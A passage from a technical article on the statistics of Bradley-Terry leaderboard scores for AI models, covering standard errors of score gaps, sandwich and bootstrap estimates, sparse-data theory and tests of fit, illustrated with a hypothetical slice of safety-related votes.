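Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B).

The covariance measures how far the errors in the two scores move together. It depends partly on where the analyst sets zero. In the three-model example, where A and B have each met C 100 times, three possible choices give these standard errors in points:

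| Choice of zero | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C scores zero | 35 | 35 | 0 | 49 |
| A scores zero | 0 | 49 | 35 | 49 |
| Scores sum to zero | 26 | 26 | 16 | 49 |

Every row uses the same votes. A model fixed at zero has no standard error because its score is set by convention rather than estimated. Every other model's standard error is then the standard error of its gap from that model. Changing the reference model can widen or narrow a score's interval, but it doesn't change the gap between A and B or that gap's standard error.

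In the last row, ignoring the covariance would give a standard error of √(26² + 26²), or 37 points, for a gap whose true standard error is 49. Ignoring it can also make the standard error too large. In the evenly spread slice of 60 models, fixing some third model's score at zero gives the scores of A and B a correlation of one half, so adding their variances gives a standard error of 84 points rather than the correct 60. If that slice's scores are instead made to sum to zero, the correlation is only −1/59 and ignoring it makes almost no difference.

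*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that making the scores sum to zero minimizes their total variance, and recommends that convention. The convention makes a table of individual scores look as precise as possible, but it can't make the gap between two scores more precise.

Arena reports a best and a worst possible rank for each model, based on intervals for the individual scores. It counts one model as definitely above another only if their score intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious for any one pair, because the standard error of a gap can never exceed the sum of the two scores' standard errors. So when two 95% intervals don't overlap, the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. But the votes may still separate two models whose intervals overlap. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026)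 uses the estimated covariance of all the scores to build an interval for each pair's gap.

### Three ways to estimate the standard error

The resistance calculation gives a model-based standard error, which is correct if the Bradley-Terry win rates are right, the votes are independent and every vote has the same weight. The calculation is quick, but software may discard the covariances needed for the standard error of a gap. For one of the methods it compares, *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) inverts the matrix of second derivatives and then uses only the diagonal, which holds the variances of the individual scores, leaving out the covariances in the other entries.

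**The sandwich.** A sandwich standard error replaces the variation that the model predicts with the variation in the actual votes. For a fit with equal weights, the covariance matrix of the scores is

L⁺ J L⁺, with J = Σ (y − p)² (e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all votes. The two outer matrices are the bread and J is the filling. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), J is close to L, and the formula reduces to L⁺, the model-based answer.

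The sandwich and model-based standard errors can differ if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Suppose the fit predicts that an AI model wins a matchup 70% of the time, when it really wins half the time. The sandwich uses the average squared error, 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29, while the model-based calculation uses 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. But if the fit predicts 50%, the squared error is 0.25 whoever wins, and the model-based calculation also uses 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two standard errors are therefore nearly equal for closely matched AI models in an unweighted fit without ties, even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the voters badly.

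*Chatbot Arena* justifies the sandwich by citing Peter Huber (1967) and Halbert White (1982), who showed that the estimates remain approximately normal, with the sandwich covariance, when the model is only an approximation. The interval then describes uncertainty about the best-fitting score, the value the estimate would settle on with unlimited votes. It doesn't measure how well that score summarizes the win rates.

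Ties make a larger difference. If an analyst records a tie as y = 1/2 in an even matchup, its squared error is zero, but the model-based formula still counts it as a full vote with an unpredictable result. In the earlier record of 20 wins, 15 losses and 65 ties, counting each tie as half a win gave a 17-point gap. The model-based standard error of that gap is 35 points, and the sandwich standard error is about 21. Dropping the ties instead gives a 50-point gap with a standard error of 59. The gap is about 0.85 standard errors from zero whether the analyst drops the ties or counts them as half-wins and uses the sandwich standard error. Dropping them therefore changes the size of the lead much more than the strength of the evidence for it. The model-based standard error understates that evidence, because it puts the 17-point gap only half a standard error from zero.

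Weights are another reason to prefer the sandwich variance. Doubling every vote's weight adds no data, but it doubles L and so halves the model-based variance. The sandwich variance stays the same because J uses the square of each weight, so it quadruples and cancels the effect of doubling L.

The basic sandwich estimator still requires independent votes. Clustered versions relax that requirement by summing the errors within each group of related results before squaring them. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates benchmarks for AI judges, clusters its results by pair.

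To bootstrap a slice of 2,000 votes, the analyst draws 2,000 votes from it at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then refits the scores, records the gap between A and B, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of those gaps estimates the standard error. Zilinskas and colleagues used 1,000 such samples for the French arena's scores.

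The bootstrap doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be exactly right, and it accounts for the covariance between the two scores if the analyst subtracts them within each resample. But drawing votes one at a time assumes that they are independent. If one person cast 50 of them, the analyst should resample voters instead, keeping each voter's votes together.

Bootstrapping also becomes unstable when a model has few wins or losses. If a model has lost only three times, about 5% of resamples will contain none of those losses, and an unpenalised fit will then push its score towards infinity. A penalty on large scores keeps the fit finite, and Arena describes an optional one for its extended Bradley-Terry fits. However, the penalty also pulls the scores together, and a standard error doesn't include that bias.

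### What the 2024 simulations found

*Chatbot Arena* compared the sandwich with the bootstrap in two ways. It first replayed 213,576 real votes and computed both kinds of interval as the votes accumulated. The intervals often looked identical. The sandwich intervals were wider in small samples but more stable, and they became narrower than the bootstrap's in large samples, which is why the paper chose the sandwich.

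Nobody knows the true scores of real models, so the replay couldn't show whether the intervals contained them. The researchers instead checked whether the intervals, widened to cover every model at once, contained the scores from the full dataset. Both methods had perfect coverage, but the researchers consider this result less meaningful than their simulation.

The simulation generated votes from made-up scores, and each setting was simulated 20 times. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time, regardless of the number of models. The two methods gave intervals of almost the same width. Intervals grew wider as the number of models increased, as the formula with K − 1 predicts.

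This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is a mild test of the sandwich estimator. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, so they didn't test how the estimator handles misspecification. The scores were also drawn from between 0 and 1 in log-odds, so no matchup could be more lopsided than 73 to 27. The estimator could behave quite differently on a small safety slice with extreme refusal rates.

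### What Arena computes now

Arena has changed its intervals several times. The first were based on Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the games. The team shuffled the votes into 1,000 orders and reported the spread of the resulting ratings. In a December 2023 update on *Chatbot Arena*, the team acknowledged that these intervals were too wide because they described the uncertainty of the original one-pass Elo ratings, while the leaderboard displayed more stable averages.

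The 2024 paper chose the sandwich, but the public leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025, according to Arena's changelog. Arena then switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, a broad class of estimates that includes logistic regression. This theorem generally gives a sandwich covariance. Arena found that the new intervals closely matched the bootstrap ones and took a fraction of the computing time. The same update gave more weight to rarely seen matchups, which made the intervals wider.

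LMArena released this code in December 2025 as part of Arena-Rank, its open-source Python package. The package fits the basic Bradley-Terry model or a version with extra terms for features such as response style. It replaces an older codebase and runs more than 30 times faster, partly because it no longer needs the bootstrap. Outside analysts can load public votes and print scores with intervals in about ten lines of code.

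Published intervals offer a rough check on the hand formula. For a model that has met many well-measured opponents, the single-score interval should be about 1.96 × 347/√n, or ±681/√n points. A leaderboard of 13 models from LMArena (2025) gives these figures:

| Votes for the model | Published interval | Hand formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2,537 | ±11 | ±13.5 |
| 3,464 | ±10 | ±11.6 |
| 6,419 | ±8 | ±8.5 |
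| 19,686 | ±6 | ±4.9 |
| 24,708 | ±5 | ±4.3 |

The formula's results are within about 25% of every published value. Ties could explain why some published intervals are narrower than the formula's, and weighting and lopsided matchups could explain why others are wider.

The example output on LMArena's Arena-Rank page gives each model's score and variance, but a claim about a gap also needs the covariance between the two scores. A March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,097.9 with a variance of 65.7, and OpenAI's o3 scores 1,079.4 with a variance of 11.1. Their 95% intervals overlap, from 1,082 to 1,114 for the Gemini preview and from 1,073 to 1,086 for o3. But if the covariance were zero, the standard error of the 18.5-point gap would be √(65.7 + 11.1), or 8.8 points, and the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 36, which excludes zero. A correlation of −0.23 between the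 two scores would widen that interval enough to include zero.

The example table doesn't include covariances, so readers can't tell which answer is right. Anyone with the vote data can find out by bootstrapping the gap itself, or by calculating the full sandwich matrix and using the two models' variances and covariance.

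## Check whether the slice has enough votes for the theory

The 60-point standard error of the gap between A and B comes from a large-sample formula. The formula assumes that the estimated gap follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve around the true gap, which is guaranteed only as the number of votes grows. The hypothetical safety slice has 60 models and about 67 votes per model. With so few votes, the fit might have no finite solution, or its 95% intervals might miss the true gap much more than 5% of the time.

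### When a finite score exists

Suppose a slice compares only A and B, and A wins all ten votes. If A's true lead were 400 points, the chance of ten straight wins would be (10/11)^10, or 39%. At 800 points it would be 91%, and at 1,200 points 99%. A larger gap always fits these votes better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Software often prints a finite number anyway, because it penalizes large scores. The usual ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2) Σ s_i² from the log-likelihood. The analyst chooses λ or accepts the software's default. For these ten votes, the penalized gap d solves 10/(1 + e^d) = λd/2.

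| Penalty λ | Reported lead of A over B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 370 points |
| 0.1 | 680 points |
| 0.01 | 1,013 points |

All three answers come from the same ten votes, so a reader needs to know λ before relying on any of them. Bayesian priors have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues explain that a normal prior on the scores gives the same estimate as a ridge penalty, and that another common prior amounts to adding fictitious votes to the data.

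A fit without a penalty has a single finite answer exactly when, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other. Lester Ford proved this in 1957, and Zermelo had also found the condition in 1929. Equivalently, if each win is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from any model to any other.

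The condition can fail even if every model has both won and lost. If three permissive models lose only to each other, the fit pushes all three infinitely far above the cautious models. The gaps among the three can stay finite, but only votes between them determine those gaps.

A model that refuses everything might win no votes, which would give it an infinitely low score. If it won as often as the ethical refusals in Pasch's data, in about 14% of battles with a winner, it would have a 5% chance of winning none of 20 votes, but only about a 0.005% chance of winning none of 67.

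Ford's condition depends on the results, so an analyst can't check it before the voting. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a condition that depends only on the planned matchups and the true win rates. Those win rates may be close to 0 or 1. The condition uses the **spectral gap**, λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted Laplacian from the previous section. (The smallest is always zero.) When λ₂ is small, the votes measure some difference between models poorly, such as the average difference between two groups that rarely meet.

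If λ₂ is at least 2 ln K for K models, the chance that no finite estimate exists is at most 2/√K. When N near-even votes are spread evenly over all pairs, λ₂ = N / (2(K − 1)). For the hypothetical slice of 60 models, λ₂ is 17, which exceeds 2 ln 60 = 8.2, so the chance that no finite estimate exists is at most 26%.

The true chance is probably far smaller. *Asymptotic theory of sparse Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of 100 models with at most one vote per pair, repeated 5,000 times for each setting. The table shows how often no finite estimate existed.

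| Average votes per model | All models equal | Best model 400 points above worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 96% |
| 21 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 99 | 0% | 0% |

With an 800-point spread, the failure rate rose to 48% at 21 votes per model but stayed at zero at 99 votes per model. Wide differences in refusal rates could produce spreads that large in a safety slice.

### Few models with many votes, or many models with few

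The oldest theory covers a fixed set of models with a growing number of votes. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* credits Dykstra with proving in 1960 that, as the votes between every pair grow without limit, the estimates approach the true scores (consistency) and become approximately normally distributed. This theory suits a developer who collects 500 votes on each pair of three models. It also roughly suits the Chatbot Arena dataset in the survey by Fang and colleagues, where 136,000 votes on 53 models give an average of about 99 per pair.

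A leaderboard that keeps adding models is harder to analyze because each new model adds another score to estimate. In some statistical problems, when the number of unknowns keeps growing like this, maximum likelihood never converges to the right answer, however much data arrive. Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, proved that it can still converge for the Bradley-Terry model when every pair meets the same fixed number of times, possibly just once. In that setting, each new model also adds votes involving every existing model.

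An error bound that Han and colleagues proved in 2026 suggests a rough dividing line between the two cases. The bound reproduces the older theory for a pair of models, but it is useful only when each model in the pair has many more votes than there are models in the fit. The hypothetical slice has only 67 votes per model for 60 models, so the many-model theory applies.

### How few votes the theorems allow

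Simons and Yao required every pair of models to be compared. Later work assumes each pair is compared with some probability p, so each model is compared with about Kp others. If Kp is below about ln K, random matchups will probably leave the comparison graph disconnected, and no method can then rank all K models. Over the next two decades, statisticians extended their guarantees to values of Kp closer to that limit.

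The earlier proofs relied on shared opponents. They showed that the models with the most overestimated and most underestimated scores had a common opponent whose own score error was close to both of theirs. The two extreme errors therefore had to be close to each other, so neither could be large.

In a sparse graph, two models may share no opponents. The 2020 paper by Han and colleagues instead builds a group around each of the two extreme models by repeatedly adding opponents with similar errors. Once each group contains more than half of all models, the groups must overlap, and a model in the overlap serves as the shared opponent.

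In 2022 Chen, Gao and Zhang proved consistency right down to the order of the ln K limit. They compared the full fit with fits that leave out one model and all its votes. In the same year, Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, proved normality at nearly the same sparsity, by leaving out two models at a time. They also showed what the error in a single score looks like:

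error in s_i ≈ (wins of i − expected wins of i) / (information in i's votes).

The expected wins are calculated from the true scores. Nearly all the error in a model's score therefore comes from luck in that model's own votes, so the rough rule based on 1/n_A + 1/n_B works in well-connected graphs.

| Work | Result | How the number of opponents per model must grow | Value for K = 427 |
|---|---|---|---|
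| Simons and Yao | Consistent and normal | K − 1 (all of them) | 426 |
| Han and colleagues, 2020 | Consistent | (ln K)³ | 222 |
| Han and colleagues, 2020 | Normal | faster than K^0.9 (ln K)^0.2 | 334 |
| Chen, Gao and Zhang | Consistent | ln K | 6 |
| Gao and colleagues | Normal | faster than (ln K)^1.5 | 15 |

The last column uses the size of Arena's text leaderboard, but its numbers aren't cutoffs, because the theorems describe growth rates and leave out constants that could be large. The theorems also apply only when the gap between the best and worst models is limited. None of these results gives a guarantee for a leaderboard whose models each have 16 opponents.

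### Uneven matchups

Real leaderboards show some pairs far more often than others. Gao and colleagues' result extends to unequal probabilities only if the most common matchup is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the rarest. In *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, Han, Tang and Xu (2024) let that ratio grow slowly. For example, if the rarest pairs meet with probability K^−0.5, the ratio must grow more slowly than K^0.05.

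In October 2026, Han and colleagues proved a result for any fixed set of matchups, however uneven. It bounds the error in every estimated gap at once:

error in the gap between i and j ≤ C × [ √(R_ij ln K) + (ln K)² / λ₂ ].

Here R_ij is the effective resistance between the two models, which is also the variance of their gap. The constant C depends on how widely the true scores spread. If λ₂ grows faster than (ln K)², the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1/K² for large K.

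The two terms come from two parts of the proof. The first part starts at the true scores and takes one step of Newton's method, a standard way to fit the model. The resulting error is a weighted sum of the independent differences between the votes and their expected values, so it is approximately normal with variance R_ij. The factor ln K allows for the pair on the leaderboard with the largest error.

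The first step treats the information in each vote as constant, although it changes as the scores move. The second step corrects this approximation by adding up squared errors from matchups across the whole graph, weighted by how much each matchup contributes to the gap between i and j. Squared errors are never negative, so they don't cancel as ordinary random errors do. They can leave a bias, but the spectral gap limits its size.

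The unevenness hardly matters for consistency alone. If each pair meets with its own probability, it is enough for K times the smallest probability to grow faster than (ln K)², however often popular pairs meet.

Normality also requires λ₂² R_ij to grow faster than (ln K)⁴. This balancing condition means that the standard error √R_ij must be much larger than the possible bias, (ln K)²/λ₂. It can hold for some pairs and fail for others, most likely those with the smallest standard errors.

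### Precise gaps with unreliable intervals

An example in the same paper shows how this happens. Suppose A and B never meet, but each gets L votes against every one of N minor models, which never meet each other. The minor models are equally strong, A beats them two thirds of the time and B one third, so A's true lead is 241 points. The error in the estimated lead, in log-odds, is approximately

3Z/√(NL) + 3/(4L),

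where Z is a standard normal variable. The first part is random error, and the second is a bias that exaggerates the lead.

With 1,000 minor models and 50 votes per matchup, the standard error is 2.3 points and the bias is 2.6. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true gap only about 80% of the time. Adding minor models makes the interval narrower but leaves the bias unchanged, so coverage gets worse. More votes per matchup would reduce both the interval's width and the bias, and the bias would shrink faster.

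Simulations by Han and colleagues followed this formula closely. With 2,048 models in total, the bias dominated when L was well below about 200, and random error dominated when L was well above that.

They also simulated 8,192 models and gave 20 of them extra votes. As the average votes for each of those 20 rose from about 70 to about 6,550, the average error in the gaps between them fell from 59 points to 7. But the coverage of their intervals fell well below 95%, while coverage for the other models stayed close to 95%. Leaderboards tend to collect extra votes on the newest and most closely watched models, so the problem could affect the gaps that people quote. A bias of a few points would matter much more for a 7-point lead than for a 25-point one.

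The extra terms in Arena's fit can have a similar problem. In May 2026 Arena added one term for voters' bias towards the model on the left in its new type of battle, and another for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, studied fits with such terms when the number of votes per pair stays fixed. In large samples, the distribution of the models' estimated scores was centered on the true values, but the distribution of the extra coefficients' estimates was not. A published estimate of how much position or style affects votes therefore warrants more caution than the scores from the same fit.

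Confidence intervals can still be accurate when comparisons are unevenly distributed. Han and colleagues took the pattern of matches among 1,076 professional tennis players, treated scores fitted to the real results as the truth, and simulated new results 1,000 times. The players had between 21 and 1,503 opponents or matches in the comparison graph, with a median of 146. λ₂ was about 2, far below (ln 1,076)² = 49, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate intervals. But for nine selected pairs, including four that had never met, the 95% intervals covered the true value in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations, about the variation expected by chance in 1,000 runs. The correction to the normal approximation was only 2% to 10% of the standard error.

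### Checks to run on a slice

An analyst can test a slice in four steps, and the last is the most informative.

1. **Connectivity.** Draw an arrow for every win and use a standard graph routine to check that the graph is strongly connected. If the fit counts ties as half-wins, draw each tie in both directions. In a slice full of mutual refusals, ties may be all that keeps some scores finite.

2. **Smallest vote count.** List each model's votes, wins and losses. The spectral gap can't exceed K/(K − 1) times the information in the least-measured model's votes, which is at most a quarter of their number. One model with 12 votes therefore holds λ₂ to about 3, however many votes the others have.

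3. **Spectral gap.** Build the weighted Laplacian from the vote counts and fitted win rates, and compute λ₂. Then compare the standard error of the gap with 173.7 × (ln K)²/λ₂, the possible bias in points if the unknown constant is 1. If the standard error is much larger, the normal approximation is probably safe. If it isn't, the simulation matters more.

4. **Simulated coverage.** Keep the slice's real matchup counts and treat the fitted scores as true. Simulate every vote, refit the scores and compute the interval for the gap between A and B. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the interval contains the gap used in the simulation. Count any run without a finite estimate as a miss.

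When there are few votes, fitted scores are more spread out than true scores because they include random error. The fourth check is therefore worth repeating with the scores pulled halfway towards their average, and again with a wider spread. All these simulated votes are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, so good coverage is not evidence that real votes do.

Dropping a model with very few votes can raise λ₂ with little loss of data, unless that model links two groups that are rarely compared. The analyst should set the minimum vote count before looking at the results. In a 2020 analysis of tennis data, Han and colleagues removed players who had never won or never lost, which eliminated those players' extreme scores. Doing the same in a safety slice could remove the model that refuses everything or the one that helps with everything.

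### Methods for small samples

When the checks fail, three methods can still get some information from the votes. The ten-vote example, in which A always beats B, shows how they differ.

**Profile likelihood** fixes the gap at one value after another and refits the other scores each time. The 95% interval contains every gap whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. For the ten votes, it runs from 270 points to infinity, so the votes put A ahead but set no upper limit on the gap. The method needs many refits, and its 1.92 cutoff is a large-sample approximation that can fail for some hypotheses when there are many models, so the analyst should check the interval's coverage by simulation too.

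**Penalized likelihood** keeps the estimate finite. In 1993, David Firth proposed a penalty that also removes the largest part of the small-sample bias. For a single matchup, it is equivalent to adding half a win to each side, so 10–0 becomes 10.5–0.5 and A leads by 529 points. The penalty's strength is fixed, whereas the analyst must choose λ in a ridge fit. But the finite estimate can look more informative than it is, and an interval based on its standard error can still be poor.

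**An exact test** uses only the direct votes between A and B. If the models were equally good, the chance of a 10–0 result in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or 0.2%. The matching exact interval runs from 140 points to infinity. This test is valid for any number of independent votes with a constant win probability, and it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model.

The exact test discards the information from all other matchups, which is about 97% of the total in the hypothetical slice. Even a unanimous result needs at least six direct votes to reach the 5% level. If the slice's 2,000 votes fell on pairs at random, only about two of the 1,770 pairs would have six or more. An exact test is therefore most useful when a developer has paid for direct comparisons.

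### Real category sizes

The table applies the third check to slices of different sizes. It assumes near-even matchups and votes spread evenly over all pairs, so real slices will usually do worse. The Arena rows estimate each category's votes by multiplying its share of prompts by the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard. According to Arena, the Expert category contained 5.5% of prompts in November 2025, and the Hard category about a third.

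| Slice | Models | Votes | Votes per model | Standard error of a gap | Possible bias, if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical safety slice | 60 | 2,000 | 67 | 60 | 172 |
| HUMAINE trust question, without ties | 28 | 8,400 | 600 | 20 | 12 |
| Small LMArena category | 178 | 52,096 | 585 | 20 | 32 |
| Arena prompts flagged unsafe, at 3% | 427 | 277,000 | 1,300 | 14 | 20 |
| Arena Expert, at 5.5% | 427 | 508,000 | 2,400 | 10 | 11 |
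| Arena Hard, at one third | 427 | 3,080,000 | 14,400 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns are in points. Arena Expert has half a million votes, but they are spread over 427 models, so it isn't clear that the normality theorem applies. HUMAINE's trust question has about a sixtieth as many votes but only 28 models, and it does slightly better on this comparison.

These results can change considerably when votes are spread unevenly across models. One model in the small LMArena category had only 121 votes, which limits λ₂ to about 30 and raises the possible bias from 32 points to at least 153. Small leaderboards are also sensitive to which votes are counted. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, it warned that models and leaderboards with fewer votes might see larger score changes.

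The hypothetical safety slice does worst on the theorem's condition. Its λ₂ is 17, barely above (ln 60)² = 16.8, and the theorem requires it to be much larger. But the tennis simulations show that this comparison can be very cautious, and the 2020 simulations are closer to the slice in size. With 100 equally strong models, the 95% intervals in the 2020 simulations had about 94% coverage at 21 votes per model and 94% to 95% at 99 votes per model. The slice is between these, with 67 votes per model.

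The interval of −92 to 142 points for A's lead is therefore probably about as reliable as its stated confidence level implies, if the votes are spread fairly evenly, no model wins or loses almost everything, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. If A had only 20 votes, its standard error against a typical model would rise from 60 points to about 88, and a few lopsided results could make even 88 too low.

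## Test whether one score per model fits the votes

The interval of −92 to 142 points for A's lead assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people vote. If it doesn't, the fitted gap between two AI models depends partly on which pairs the platform showed, and collecting more votes doesn't remove that dependence.

### What the model requires

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap is the same whoever the opponents are. Suppose A beats C 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and B beats C 65% of the time, which is odds of 13 to 7. A's odds against B must then be

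(4/1) ÷ (13/7) = 2.15 to 1,

a win rate of 68%. Putting any other model in C's place has to give the same answer.

This rule implies a looser property that Fang and colleagues describe, called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This property prevents rock-paper-scissors cycles. But votes can satisfy it and still break the odds rule, so a lack of cycles doesn't show that the Bradley-Terry model fits.

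Votes on refusals may not follow the odds rule. Suppose two models refuse a request for instructions, one politely and one curtly, and voters prefer the polite refusal 75% of the time. A third model complies and beats the curt refusal 96% of the time. Under the odds rule, the polite refusal should beat the compliant answer 11% of the time. But voters who wanted the instructions may not care how politely a model refused, in which case the polite refusal would win only 4% of the time, the same as the curt one.

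Mixing prompt types can also break the rule, even if one score per model fits each type perfectly. For example, half the prompts in a slice might be dangerous and half might only sound dangerous. On the dangerous prompts, B complies, A gives general information and C refuses, and voters reward compliance. On the harmless prompts, all three models answer, and B writes the worst answers.

| | Dangerous prompts | Harmless prompts | Whole slice |
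|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| A beats C | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| B beats C | 99% | 31% | 65% |

Apart from rounding, the first two columns obey the odds rule. Their average doesn't. Under the rule, A should beat B 68% of the time, but it wins only 50%. The permissive model and the more cautious one swap ranks between the two types of prompt, and a single score per model can't represent that.

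### One set of preferences, several gaps

Even with unlimited votes at the win rates in the last column, A's fitted lead over B depends on how often voters compare the two models.

| Votes on A against B, relative to each other pair | Fitted lead of A | Predicted win rate of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 points | 68% |
| The same number | 37 points | 55% |
| Ten times as many | 5 points | 51% |
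| Nearly all the votes | close to 0 | 50% |

With no direct votes between A and B, the fit estimates the gap between them from their records against C. With equal numbers of votes on every pair, it predicts 55% for A over B, 75% for A over C and 70% for B over C, each about 5 percentage points off. As the share of direct votes grows, the prediction for A over B approaches the true head-to-head rate.

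If the example changed slightly so that B beat A 55% of the time, their order would depend on how often voters compared them directly. A would still lead by 133 points if voters never did, but B would lead by 35 if nearly all the votes were between the two.

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no choice of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities. The fit then converges to the best-fitting scores, which minimize

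−Σ q_ij [P_ij ln p_ij + (1 − P_ij) ln(1 − p_ij)].

The sum runs over all pairs, q_ij is the share of votes on that pair, P_ij is the true rate at which i beats j, and p_ij is the rate the scores predict. The shares q_ij make up the matchup distribution, so changing them changes the answer. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* avoids this dependence by weighting every pair equally in its target and reweighting the votes to match.

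Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, give a more extreme example with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest, whose win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of those games. Player 2 wins 1% of its games against player 1 and 70% against player 4. With unlimited data, the fit puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2.

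The paper also simulated 10,000 games and bootstrapped the scores, as Chatbot Arena once did. The intervals were 125 to 203 points for player 2 and 726 to 813 for player 3. A reader would be very confident that player 3 was stronger.

### When the order still has a meaning

Tang and colleagues also prove that if every model faces the same mix of opponents, the best-fitting scores rank the models by their average win rates, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. At the best fit, each model's average predicted win rate equals its true average win rate. When the mix of opponents is the same, a single increasing function converts every model's score into that average, so a model with a higher score also has a higher average win rate. The result still holds if some models appear more often than others, as long as they do so against every opponent.

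In the three-model example where every pair meets equally often, A wins 65% of its battles on average and B wins 57.5%, so A ranks first although the two are equal head to head. With 60 models, B could beat A 60% of the time and still rank below A, because their direct contest is only one of the 59 that make up each model's average. A 25-point lead when every pair meets equally often therefore means that A does better on average against the other models, not necessarily that voters prefer A to B.

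Real matchups are distributed less evenly than the theorem requires. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Tang and colleagues examined, the scores of the two models in a battle had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models tended to meet each other.

### What the sandwich standard error leaves out

With 1,000 votes on each pair in the three-model example, the model-based standard error of A's lead is 9.3 points and the sandwich standard error is 9.4. The sandwich interval runs from 19 to 56 points. With 100,000 votes on each pair, it runs from 35 to 39 points.

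If A and B never meet and each has 1,000 votes against C, the interval instead runs from 98 to 168 points. Each interval is valid for the gap that best fits its own matchups, but neither contains zero, the true head-to-head gap. A sandwich standard error can't be used to check whether the estimate comes from the right mix of matchups for a safety claim.

### Tests of fit

A sensible first check compares the votes on each pair with the fitted prediction. If i won w of its n battles against j and the fit predicts a win rate of p, the standardized residual is

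(w − np) / √(np(1 − p)).

With 1,000 votes per pair, A wins about 54 fewer battles against B than the fit predicts, a residual of −3.4. With 100 votes per pair, the expected residual is only −1.1, which looks like noise. Residuals are most useful when grouped. For example, an analyst could average them over all battles between a model that often refuses and one that rarely does, or separately over dangerous and harmless prompts.

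Every test of fit needs more than one chain of comparisons between models. If A and B have each met only C, the two fitted score gaps match the two win rates exactly, so every residual is zero even if the implied gap between A and B is wrong. Once A and B meet, the analyst can compare their direct gap with the indirect one through C. In the example, the direct gap is 0 points and the indirect gap is 133.

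| Votes on each of the three pairs | Standard error of the mismatch | Chance of detecting it at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 149 points | 15% |
| 50 | 94 points | 29% |
| 100 | 66 points | 52% |
| 200 | 47 points | 81% |

The hypothetical safety slice averages 1.13 votes per pair, too few for any single loop to reveal even this large a mismatch. It also has 34,220 possible triangles, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 1,700 false alarms even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true.

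Counting cycles in the raw results is even worse. If three models are equally good and each pair gets one vote, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle is convincing only if there are enough votes to show that each of its three majorities is unlikely to be due to chance.

A likelihood-ratio test combines the evidence from all pairs. The analyst fits the Bradley-Terry model, then fits a separate win rate for every pair, and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and every pair has many votes, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of observed pairs minus (K − 1), where K is the number of models in a connected comparison graph. With about one vote per pair, the separate win rates fit nearly every vote perfectly and the chi-squared approximation fails.

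Tang and colleagues use a version of the test that works better with sparse data. They split the votes in half, build two predictors from the first half, and test whether adding them to the Bradley-Terry model improves its fit to the second half. With only two predictors, the test has good power to detect the kind of misfit those predictors describe, but little power to detect any other kind.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, study the smallest misfit that any test could reliably detect, where misfit is roughly the typical difference between the true win rates and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. For K models with k votes on every pair, the smallest detectable misfit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Kk). A single pair would give only 1/√k, so pooling votes across pairs helps considerably when there are many models.

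Their statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and predicted win rates, weighted by the models' strengths. Chance alone makes squared differences positive, so the statistic replaces the squared win rate (w/n)² with w(w − 1)/(n(n − 1)), which on average equals the square of the true rate. This correction needs at least two votes on a pair. If the slice's 2,000 votes fell on pairs at random, about 550 of the 1,770 pairs would have that many.

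If the unknown constant in the theorem is 1, the smallest detectable misfit is about 12 percentage points for the safety slice and 4 points for the trust, ethics and safety question in HUMAINE. The slice doesn't meet the theorem's requirement of two votes per pair, so its figure could be larger. When pairs have unequal numbers of votes, Makur and Singh set the cutoff with a permutation test. An analyst could also simulate votes from the fitted scores to see how large the statistic gets by chance.

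Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the scores rank models in order of average win rate. Makur and Singh construct cases in which a misfit shrinking like 1/√K is enough to reverse two models. With a fixed number of votes per pair, that is about the smallest misfit their test can detect. This doesn't contradict the theorem about maximum-likelihood scores and average win rates, because Makur and Singh compute scores with a Markov chain method.

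### How badly arena votes fit

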